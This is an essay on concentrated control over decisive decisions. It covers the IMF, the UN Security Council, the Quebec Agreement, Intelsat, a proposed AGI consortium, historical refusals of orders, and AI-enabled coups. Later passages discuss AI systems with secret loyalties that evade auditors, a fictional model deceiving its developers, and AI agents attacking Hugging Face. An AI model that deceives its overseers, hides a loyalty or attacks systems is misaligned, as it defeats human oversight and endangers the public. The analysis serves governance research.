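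The United States held up reforms to the IMF for five years. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on reforms that would give more weight to countries such as China and Brazil. Important parts needed the acceptance of three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, which gave the United States a veto. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that the United States still hadn't accepted them in April 2015. President Barack Obama's administration wanted the reforms, but Congress didn't approve them until December 2015. If a country's own law gives its legislature a say, several parties inside that country can therefore each block a decision.

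Ordinary decisions, including most loans, need only half the votes, so the American share isn't enough to veto them. The political scientist Randall Stone nevertheless argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the United States controls the IMF when it cares enough. In his account, members follow the formal rules in ordinary times, and the leading state takes over informally when the stakes are high. According to PONARS Eurasia's summary of his argument, also titled *Controlling Institutions*, only the managing director can make proposals. A government that can persuade the managing director and a few staff has therefore mostly secured the outcome it wants before the other countries' representatives see anything.

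The Mexican crisis of 1995 fits this account. After failing to get loan guarantees through Congress, President Bill Clinton announced a rescue on 31 January that included $17.8 billion from the IMF. This was $10 billion more than the IMF had offered a few days earlier. The IMF's executive board approved the loan the next day, but several European directors abstained, partly because they had so little time to consider it.

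Stone thinks the other members tolerate this because they would be worse off if the United States left, and that the United States usually restrains itself because they could leave too. If that is right, a consortium's voting shares would be a fair guide to how it sets prices for using its AI, but a poor one to who decides in an emergency.

### Resolutions that arrive nearly finished

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to pass a resolution, but any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto one. Ignoring abstentions, each permanent member's vote decides the outcome in 848 combinations of the other members' votes, while each elected member's vote does so in 84. By the same calculation as before, the fifteen members are equivalent to about seven members with equal power.

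Even seven may be too high, because the index doesn't reflect who writes the proposals. Diplomats from Britain, France and the United States draft most resolutions, and the elected members often see a text only after the permanent five have largely agreed on it. An elected member can then ask for changes or vote against the resolution, but has little time to build support for a different one.

A veto can stop the UN Security Council from authorising an action, but it can't physically stop a government that has its own army. In March 2003 the United States and Britain dropped a draft resolution on Iraq that France had threatened to veto, and invaded anyway.

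The euro crisis produced even smaller groups. Seventeen countries used the euro in autumn 2011, when eight people began meeting as the Frankfurt Group. They were the German chancellor Angela Merkel, the French president Nicolas Sarkozy, the heads of the IMF and the European Central Bank, and four senior figures from other European institutions. No treaty gave the group any powers. That November the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, planned a referendum on the terms of Greece's rescue. Merkel and Sarkozy told him that Greece would get no more money until it had voted, and that the real question was whether it wanted to keep the euro. He dropped the referendum and left office within days.

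Small countries did keep some power. Enlarging the euro's rescue fund needed every member's approval, and in October 2011 Slovakia's parliament voted against it. The vote delayed the plan for two days, until the Slovak opposition agreed to support it in return for an early election. The permanent fund set up the next year can act in an emergency with 85% of the votes. Germany, France and Italy each still have enough votes to block such a decision alone, but Slovakia has less than 1%.

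### How Churchill consented to the bomb

The closest precedent for sharing control of a decisive technology is the *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. They agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, never to use it against each other, and not to share information about it with a third country unless both agreed. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", which on paper gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb.

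The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Its first members were Stimson, Bush and Conant for the United States, Field Marshal John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin for Britain, and the minister C. D. Howe for Canada. Canada hadn't signed the agreement. Churchill sent its prime minister a copy afterwards, with the news that Roosevelt had accepted his suggestion of a seat for Howe, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The committee agreed the programme of work, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant. It had no power of its own to decide whether to use the bomb.

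Few people in either country knew that the British veto existed. The US Congress didn't learn of the agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how Churchill refused to brief the Cabinet or the chiefs of staff fully on the project. In March 1944, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, asked him to tell more people, and Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?"

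Anderson had studied the chemistry of uranium and understood the bomb much better than Churchill. He wanted Britain to press for international control of atomic energy before anyone used the weapon, and to consider inviting the Soviet Union to help design the scheme. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Lord Halifax, by then ambassador in Washington, supported him. After Churchill turned him down twice, Anderson's group arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case in person, but Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to Cherwell about other things. Anderson's group then helped Bohr to see Roosevelt, hoping that the president would persuade Churchill. But the two leaders rejected the idea in September 1944 and ordered enquiries into whether Bohr was leaking secrets.

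The request for British consent reached London on 30 April 1945. Churchill took nearly three weeks to answer Anderson's first note about it and almost another month to return the draft instructions. He initialled the final text on 1 July. Three days later the Combined Policy Committee met at the Pentagon with only four members present: Stimson, Bush, Howe and Dill's successor, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson. Wilson gave Britain's consent, which covered every atomic bomb that the United States might drop on Japan. The committee didn't vote; *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that it "took note".

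Anderson, Cherwell and Halifax all had doubts about using the bomb without first giving a warning or trying diplomacy, and Halifax had suggested 48 hours' notice directly to Stimson, but none of them could withhold Britain's consent. Attlee, the deputy prime minister, knew nothing about the weapon until he replaced Churchill in late July. The agreement had given a second country a veto, but in practice this added only Churchill to the people who controlled the decision.

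Churchill alone gave Britain's consent to the atomic attack on Japan, and historians disagree about why he gave it so easily. The official British histories describe the consent as a formality, since Britain was too weak to refuse. Others think Churchill wanted the bomb as a threat against the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that Churchill didn't grasp how much the bomb would change until 22 July, when he read the full report of the first test. Hymans cites Churchill's slow replies and his suggestion to Truman on 18 July, after hearing of the test, that the Allies soften their surrender terms. Even Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing the attack if the United States was determined to go ahead.

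Senators who learned of the veto urged the administration to end it, and a new arrangement did so in January 1948. The arrangement was a committee minute, so it didn't need Senate approval. It also gave the United States all of the Belgian Congo's uranium for two years. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told Congress's atomic energy committee that the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. The Combined Policy Committee survived, mainly to share out raw materials and oversee cooperation, as Arneson explains in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

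In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told Attlee he wouldn't consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, recorded the promise in a single copy, outside the official account. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes, saying Truman had since corrected himself. The British took it out of the version they exchanged but kept it in their own files.

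### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, concentrated much of its control in one company. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years. COMSAT also cast the American votes, which made up about 61% of the total at the start in 1964, so the other members could not pass anything important without it.

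As other countries sent more calls and television by satellite, the American share fell. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40%, and by the 1980s the United States had about a quarter. The new rules also let the board pass a measure if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes, so the largest member could no longer block a measure alone. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

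American dominance declined because votes depended on use of the system, and because other countries could renegotiate while the United States still wanted them as customers and partners. Britain had much less to bargain with in 1948, when the United States already had the bomb.

### A consortium to build AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for a consortium that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan is unusually specific about who would make decisions, but Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

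The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train leading models themselves, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies couldn't vote.

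Most decisions would need a simple majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide these alone, so its Banzhaf index would be 100%. Forethought accepts this as necessary to get the United States to join.

Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the principles it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and any four of them could block a decision. But the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the requirement for founders to agree. Under that draft, if companies bought all of the last 23% and the 10% set aside for other countries carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the 67 remaining votes. That 78% would be enough to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

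One or more existing AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the work under contract. The member governments would then depend on those companies' executives to tell them what the models could do, much as a board of directors depends on management.

Forethought proposes safeguards because the United States might seize the project once it had AGI. Half of the computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. Every founding country's leader would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that decrypting them would require at least six.

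These protections are better than a signed agreement, but they have gaps. Soldiers who controlled a data centre might be able to disconnect its kill switch. A model also has to be decrypted in some form while it runs, so the people operating it might be able to copy the weights unless the chips protect them. The other founders could defect too, since any six of them could decrypt the weights without the United States.

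Timing is another weakness. The treaty would be temporary, and a permanent one would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids fixing the rules too early, but the other members might have to negotiate the permanent treaty after the United States had stopped needing them.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes instead to let investors around the world buy shares in a company that develops AGI within a framework set by its government. It argues that this would be more practical than copying Intelsat or the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI comes soon. Far more people would have a financial stake, but shareholders rarely choose a company's directors in practice, and the host government would still control the police and the army.

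### What several national vetoes could still do

Even if a consortium has a small staff and only six or seven leaders who matter, it differs from a company with a board, mainly because its leaders don't owe their jobs to one another. A chief executive can often influence who joins her board, but an American president can't replace the prime minister of Japan. Each leader also has their own scientists and intelligence services, so the staff would find it harder to mislead all of them at once.

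As with a company's board, national vetoes are most useful when the staff need permission to act. If the staff needed approval for the next large training run, four reluctant founders could stop it under Forethought's rule for major decisions. If the staff could carry on until told to stop, any four founders could block the order to stop.

More members mean more people who might leak or steal the weights, as Forethought acknowledges. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, came to Los Alamos as part of the British team.

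Britain later had a much firmer veto over some American nuclear weapons than the Quebec Agreement had given it. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England, and launching one required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. Neither government could fire those missiles alone, though the United States had many others it could launch without Britain's consent.

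## When have subordinates and colleagues stopped a leader?

The British officers who held launch keys for the Thor missiles had a recognised right to refuse, but most people who have stopped a leader had no such right. Colleagues have sometimes succeeded by voting a leader out of office, subordinates by ignoring or stalling his orders, and staff by threatening to leave together. However, removal usually comes too late to stop a particular decision, and there is less evidence for some famous refusals than their reputation suggests.

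### Khrushchev's colleagues tried twice

Insiders have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose fall he could explain, insiders from the leader's circle, government or security forces removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

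The 68% leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left under the rules, and it counts only successful attempts, so it isn't the chance that colleagues will stop a bad leader. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010 and found that about half failed. The insiders often wanted the job themselves. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, for example, removed Tunisia's president in 1987 and then ruled for 23 years.

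Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues tried to remove him twice. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium wanted to dismiss him, but he insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could do so. Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, used military planes to bring its members to Moscow. The committee kept Khrushchev and removed his main opponents.

In 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny prepared more carefully. They sounded out Central Committee members one at a time over several months and recruited the head of the KGB, whose men guarded Khrushchev. A bodyguard who had heard about the plot warned Khrushchev's son, but Khrushchev went on holiday to the Black Sea anyway. On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned and asked him to come back for a meeting. Over the next two days, the Presidium's members criticised him to his face. Only Anastas Mikoyan suggested keeping him in a lesser post. Khrushchev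 agreed to retire, and the Central Committee approved his retirement on 14 October.

Svolik classes Khrushchev's removal in 1964 as a coup, a term he uses for any forced removal by an insider, although the plotters followed party procedure. One of the charges they had prepared was that Khrushchev had risked a world war over Cuba. But his colleagues hadn't stopped him at the time, and the minutes from October 1962 show that the Presidium supported each of his changes of position.

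### Leaders who removed the objectors first

Khrushchev reportedly told Mikoyan afterwards that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire. By the end of the 1930s, Stalin had killed most of the people who might have tried. Khrushchev revealed in 1956 that the police had shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934.

In Svolik's account of how a leader reaches this position, allies can deter a dictator only by threatening to remove him, because no court will make him keep his promises to them. If they try and fail, they may be killed. To use invented numbers, if an ally values stopping one small grab for power at 10 and would lose 100 in a failed rebellion, he should rebel only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. A leader can therefore get away with a small grab, and the power he gains makes the next rebellion harder to win. After several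 grabs, his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik expects this to happen rarely, because allies can often stop a leader early. Leaders who get that far seldom fall to their colleagues. For example, Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein.

Saddam Hussein purged Iraq's ruling party in July 1979, within a week of becoming president. He had the names of supposed conspirators read aloud at a party meeting while guards led the men out. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, and Saddam reportedly made surviving officials join the firing squads.

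Svolik argues that regular meetings of a ruling committee make such takeovers harder. Fixed rules about who attends and what they decide let members see what the leader is doing, and if he breaks those rules, they can see what he intends.

### Speer, Schlesinger and the trouble with sources

Subordinates can stop a single order without removing anyone. On 19 March 1945, as Allied armies advanced into Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything there that the enemy could use, including factories, railways and stores. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, urged generals, factory managers and regional party leaders to hold back. At the end of the month Hitler demanded that Speer declare his faith in victory. Speer gave him a vague statement of loyalty and obtained a new decree putting his own ministry in charge of the demolitions. He then told people to disable factories temporarily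 instead of destroying them.

Much of this account comes from Speer, who had strong reasons to exaggerate his part because he was on trial for his life at Nuremberg, largely over his use of forced labour. The judges mentioned his resistance to the demolitions as a mitigating circumstance when they sentenced him to 20 years. The historian Heinrich Schwendemann later drew attention to a memorandum dated 18 March 1945, the day before Hitler's order, in which Speer proposed committing everything to the defence of the Rhine and the Oder. Other people also had good reasons to ignore Hitler, since owners wanted to keep their factories and local officials expected the Allies within weeks. Speer probably helped save the factories, but many of them might have survived without him.

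The story about James Schlesinger, President Richard Nixon's last secretary of defence, is harder to confirm. In the usual version, Schlesinger feared in the summer of 1974 that Nixon, who was facing impeachment and reportedly drinking heavily, might do something reckless. He told military commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear launch order from the president.

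No written instruction from Schlesinger has come to light. Soon after Nixon resigned in August, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had watched for orders that went outside the normal chain of command. That is a weaker claim, since such an order could be a telephone call to a single troop commander. The evidence that his instruction covered nuclear orders is mostly what people recalled later. Nixon never gave a nuclear launch order, so the instruction was never tested. An officer with a valid code and a few minutes to act might have obeyed the president anyway.

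### Six hours in Seoul

The evidence from South Korea is much better, because many of those involved have testified in court. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree then banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, where his opponents had a majority.

Very few people planned Yoon's declaration of martial law. His main partner was the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. According to prosecutors, Yoon had also discussed emergency measures over several months with the generals in charge of military counterintelligence, special forces and the defence of the capital. The law required him to consult the cabinet, but he called only 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and nine others heard too late or not at all. Several of the 11 testified that he simply told them what he had decided,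 as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Police closed the gates and special forces broke into the building, but members climbed the fences while their staff barricaded the doors. Just after 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 a.m.

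The members won this race partly because soldiers didn't try very hard. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled military flights over central Seoul, held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody had told him what they were for. Yoon's secrecy had kept objectors out of the planning, but it also meant an officer he needed hadn't agreed to help. Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, also held back. He testified that Yoon telephoned him and told him to break down the doors and drag people out, but Yoon disputes this account. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had been ordered to bring out lawmakers and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

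The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the quick vote both to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their tasks passively. But the troops had flown to the Assembly and smashed its windows. If they had arrived before 151 members got inside, their later reluctance might not have been enough. In January 2025 presidential guards obeyed Yoon and blocked investigators who came to arrest him. Most of them stood aside when the investigators returned 12 days later.

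In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean* reports that the court found he had illegally used troops and police to take over the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a considerable time. His lawyers say he meant only to alert the public to the opposition's obstruction. Both sides have appealed, and the prosecutors want the death penalty. The ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). In a separate case, the Supreme Court has upheld a seven-year sentence, partly because Yoon denied ministers their right to deliberate, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

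The courts have disagreed about what the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, should have done. The trial court held that, as the second most powerful person in the government, he had a duty to stop the declaration. The appeals court narrowed his liability. In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent part of the case back by nine votes to three. The majority found that Han's call for a cabinet meeting didn't prove he meant to help Yoon, since a meeting could not have constrained Yoon. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* quotes the court's observation that Yoon went on television as soon as he had a quorum. If the majority is right, the cabinet's formal veto could not have stopped him.

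### Hitler on the telephone

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 had been planning for much longer than anyone who resisted in Seoul, but they failed within a day. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew to Berlin, sure that it had killed Hitler. The plotters intended to take over the capital with Valkyrie, an existing plan for the Reserve Army to put down unrest, so most of the soldiers wouldn't know they were taking part in a coup.

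Hitler had survived, and the plotters in Berlin lost about three hours waiting for reliable news. They also hadn't cut all of Hitler's communications. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion had sealed off the government quarter on the plotters' orders, went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who phoned Hitler and put Remer on the line. Hitler told Remer to crush the revolt, and he did. Friedrich Fromm, the head of the Reserve Army, had Stauffenberg and three others shot that night. The regime later executed about 200 people for their part in the plot.

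The plotters relied on soldiers obeying orders without question, which worked only until the soldiers heard from someone more senior. The Assembly's vote gave Korean soldiers a lawful reason to stop, and they could watch the vote live on their phones.

### The AI employees' letter

Unlike soldiers, staff at AI companies can put pressure on their employers by quitting or threatening to quit. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used that threat to bring Sam Altman back, which defeated the board's attempt to remove him. In 2018, Google's staff opposed their own management over Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About 4,000 signed a letter against the project and about a dozen resigned. Google didn't renew the contract, but the Pentagon found other suppliers and the project continued.

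On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later collected more than 1,200 signatures. It warns that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and it contains no threat to resign or stop work.

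The letter also had support from leaders, so it didn't set staff against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signers disagreed about what the tools should be. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

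It is hard to find a decision that the letter changed. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down, citing the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face attack. Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase and linked to the letter, but didn't say that it had changed his mind. Altman agreed and said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The letter may have contributed to those discussions, though the attack would probably have started them anyway.

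The letter had some influence on policy work outside the companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent most of the following week working out proposals for regulation, which they published on 5 August in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Congress stayed divided and inactive (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). The signers had written to the government because they thought no company would stop alone, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a company which thinks its technology is unsafe can just stop, without anyone forcing it to (凤凰网, *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*, 2026).

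In December, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) still described the companies as racing ahead, apart from OpenAI's pause of a few weeks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. The letter made it easier to talk about slowing down, but there is little sign that it slowed anything.

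In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, with bringing worries about safety into the mainstream. But a resignation also removes an objector from the company, so if the most cautious employees leave first, the next dangerous order will meet less resistance.

### What a refusal needs to work

People can't stop a decision they learn about afterwards, and most of Yoon's ministers had only minutes' notice before he declared martial law. Knowing in time isn't always enough, since Khrushchev's colleagues knew about the Cuban crisis early enough to object and still supported him.

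Refusal also stops a leader only if the leader needs the people who refuse. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too. Robert Bork, the next official in line, fired the prosecutor that evening. Nixon needed only one willing person, although the public outcry soon forced him to accept a new prosecutor. A subordinate can be harder to replace when the leader has little time. Yoon could have found another colonel to approve the helicopters, but not before the National Assembly voted to lift martial law.

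Refusing an order is also much easier when others resist too. In his obedience experiments of the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 out of 40 continued to the maximum. When two other participants, secretly working for Milgram, refused partway through, only 4 out of 40 did. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the drop is very large. Romania's army likewise stopped firing on protesters in December 1989 only after the protests had spread across the country.

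People who might refuse therefore need to know that others will refuse too. A public vote can show this to everyone at once. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed the 2026 letter partly to create such common knowledge. If a dangerous order comes, more than 1,200 employees will at least know that many colleagues share their worries.

Finally, people have to be able to survive refusing, both physically and financially. Stauffenberg was executed. AI researchers risk much less, but The Hill reported in June 2024 that 13 current and former employees of AI companies had complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. Until that May, OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing staff who wouldn't promise not to criticise it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks large majorities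 in the Congress elected in November 2026 might support legal protection for AI whistleblowers.

If each of these four conditions held independently 70% of the time, all four would hold in only 24% of cases. In reality they tend to fail together. A purge makes refusal deadly, replaces the people the leader needed with loyal ones, and leaves survivors afraid to talk to one another.

### Which refusals people remember

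Successful refusals are well known partly because they make good stories and the people who refused often live to tell them. Officers who objected and lost are much less known, and people rarely write memoirs about orders that everyone obeyed. Retellings also tend to exaggerate the successes. The popular version of Vasily Arkhipov's part on the Soviet submarine goes well beyond his own account, and Henry Stimson is famous for sparing Kyoto, although the atomic bombs fell on other cities.

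Nobody can say how often refusal works, because there is no list of dangerous orders that includes the ones people carried out. The record also leaves out an unknown number of orders that leaders never gave because they expected subordinates to refuse. Famous cases may therefore exaggerate how often open refusal succeeds and hide how often the prospect of it restrains leaders.

### When the subordinates are the usurpers

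Subordinates who disobey may be taking power that isn't theirs. If Schlesinger did tell officers to check launch orders with him or Kissinger, he gave the two of them a veto over an elected president that no law provided. He may have been right about Nixon, but a defence secretary who wanted a war could use the same method to ignore a president who opposed it.

In April 1961, four retired French generals and several regiments seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. They thought they were saving their country from a disastrous leader. De Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts listened on transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with the generals, which ended the revolt within days.

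The conscripts were more justified than the generals because they supported an elected government that could still answer for its policy. Refusing to act is also usually easier to undo than seizing a city. But refusal can also override people who have the authority to decide. Engineers who refused to install a safety fix that the board had ordered would be deciding the matter themselves, and OpenAI's staff in 2023 overrode directors who had acted within their legal powers.

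It therefore matters whether the person who refuses openly appeals to somebody with the authority to settle the dispute. The Korean officers' reluctance gave the Assembly time to use a power it already had under the constitution. An AI company could give its staff a similar authority to appeal to by naming in advance who would rule at short notice on a disputed refusal. This would protect an engineer who refused an illegal order, and also a chief executive whose staff refused a lawful one only because they disagreed with it.

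## Could advanced AI let leaders do without other people's cooperation?

The reluctant soldiers in Seoul and the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave had power because their leaders needed their cooperation. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* that sufficiently capable AI could end that dependence and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

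They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. They then imagine AI that can control robots and is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. They estimate that companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A leader with that workforce wouldn't have to persuade anyone to cooperate. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole army, because some past coups needed only a few battalions while the other troops stayed out of the way.

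AI could make it harder for people to stop work by refusing to do it, long before it replaced everyone. If *n* people know how to do a job and it needs *k* of them, the work stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 refuse. In the invented company, 40 people can run the servers and a release needs 25 of them, so 16 would have to refuse. If AI agents cut the number needed to 5, 36 would have to refuse. Once the agents can do everything, people can't stop the work by refusing.

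Cutting staff has the opposite effect for a while. If the company dismisses all but six of those 40 people and still needs five, any two of the six can stop a release. Human cooperation could therefore be most valuable shortly before leaders no longer need it.

### Open and secret loyalty

*Singular loyalty* is an AI system's disposition to obey one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect it by default, since armies and governments would face pressure to buy systems that obey the law. But they describe how it could come about without a plot. In one example, an army facing a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state argues that the robots must obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The army trains them to follow both him and the law but doesn't settle which takes priority, so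 some of the robots will carry out illegal orders.

A clearer rule is hard to write, because leaders have real authority and nobody wants an army that ignores the government. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what is legal. A rule to obey the law also leaves gaps. In another example, a company's managers train a system to follow any legal instruction and reject wider ethical limits as bad for productivity. Some instructions might be legal even though they could later help someone seize power.

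A system has a *secret loyalty* if it has the same disposition but appears to serve its institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. If AI systems build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the company supplies to an army. Somebody outside the chain of command would then have effective control of the army, while its generals and a defence minister remained formally in charge.

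In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. It would have taken a lot of technical work, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was easy to discover. AI that could do the technical work would remove many of the potential witnesses, but it might also improve detection. The three don't claim to know whether concealment or detection would improve faster. They worry most about auditors who have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or who can't see enough of its training data.

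### How access narrows inside a company

Leaders could also gain power over everyone else if only a few people could use the most capable systems, known as *exclusive access*. The number of leading AI companies may fall as costs rise or if a government merges them. Within each company or government project, access could narrow in two ways.

One way leaders could end up with AI abilities that others lack is through safety restrictions. In 2025, employees of AI companies could use new models with few safety limits some months before the public got more restricted versions. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reasons to keep the riskiest abilities from most of its staff too. But the people who are hardest to refuse might exempt themselves. A chief executive could say she needs full access to do her job, and a president could cite national security.

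Automating research could also reduce the number of people who know what the best models can do. Many people know now because AI researchers need those models for their work. Once AI systems do the research, the company has less reason to let people use them. Engineers who lose access under a safety rule but keep their jobs can complain that the rule gets in the way, which engineers replaced by AI can't do.

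Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing AI's general strategic and intellectual abilities as widely as is safe. Where public release is too risky, they would still give access to many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. A leader's opponents would then have AI advice as good as hers, though not the authority of her position. Sharing an ability such as hacking more widely also creates more chances for misuse.

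### AI 2027's committee

AI 2027, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, illustrates how few people might be left in control. In one of its two endings, a company called OpenBrain has evidence that its best model is deceiving it. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so the outcome would have been reversed if two members of the majority had voted the other way.

The president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell OpenBrain most of the computing power of five rival companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Its members realise that the document setting out the AI's behaviour is vague about whose orders the AI should follow, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top.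 Some members fantasise about taking over the world but hold back, partly because their allies or the AI systems might betray them.

The committee adopts two safeguards. Every member has to approve any change to the document, so each of the ten to twenty members can veto a change in whom the AI obeys. Every member can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so none of them can secretly ask the AI how to outmanoeuvre the others. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties the same access to the AI's advice, partly on principle and partly because somebody might tell the public if it favoured one.

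These rules protect the members from one another much better than they protect everyone else. If the whole committee agreed to keep power, the safeguards wouldn't stop it. According to the scenario's summary, rulers with fully loyal AI could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't recommend this path. In July 2026 it proposed both slowing down and spreading power across more companies and countries.

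This story helps show what a small committee would have to agree on, such as who could change a model's loyalties and who could read the chief executive's conversations with it. Most AI companies have not had to settle these questions in public. A story can't, however, show how many people would really be in charge.

### The chief executive as dictator

In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, only one person directs the AI. Members of the team put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself doesn't take over. Someone who thought an AI takeover 40% likely would multiply these figures by 0.6, giving 1.2% to 12% overall. The team thinks the probability is higher if small groups are included. These are all guesses, and the tenfold range within one team shows how uncertain they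 are.

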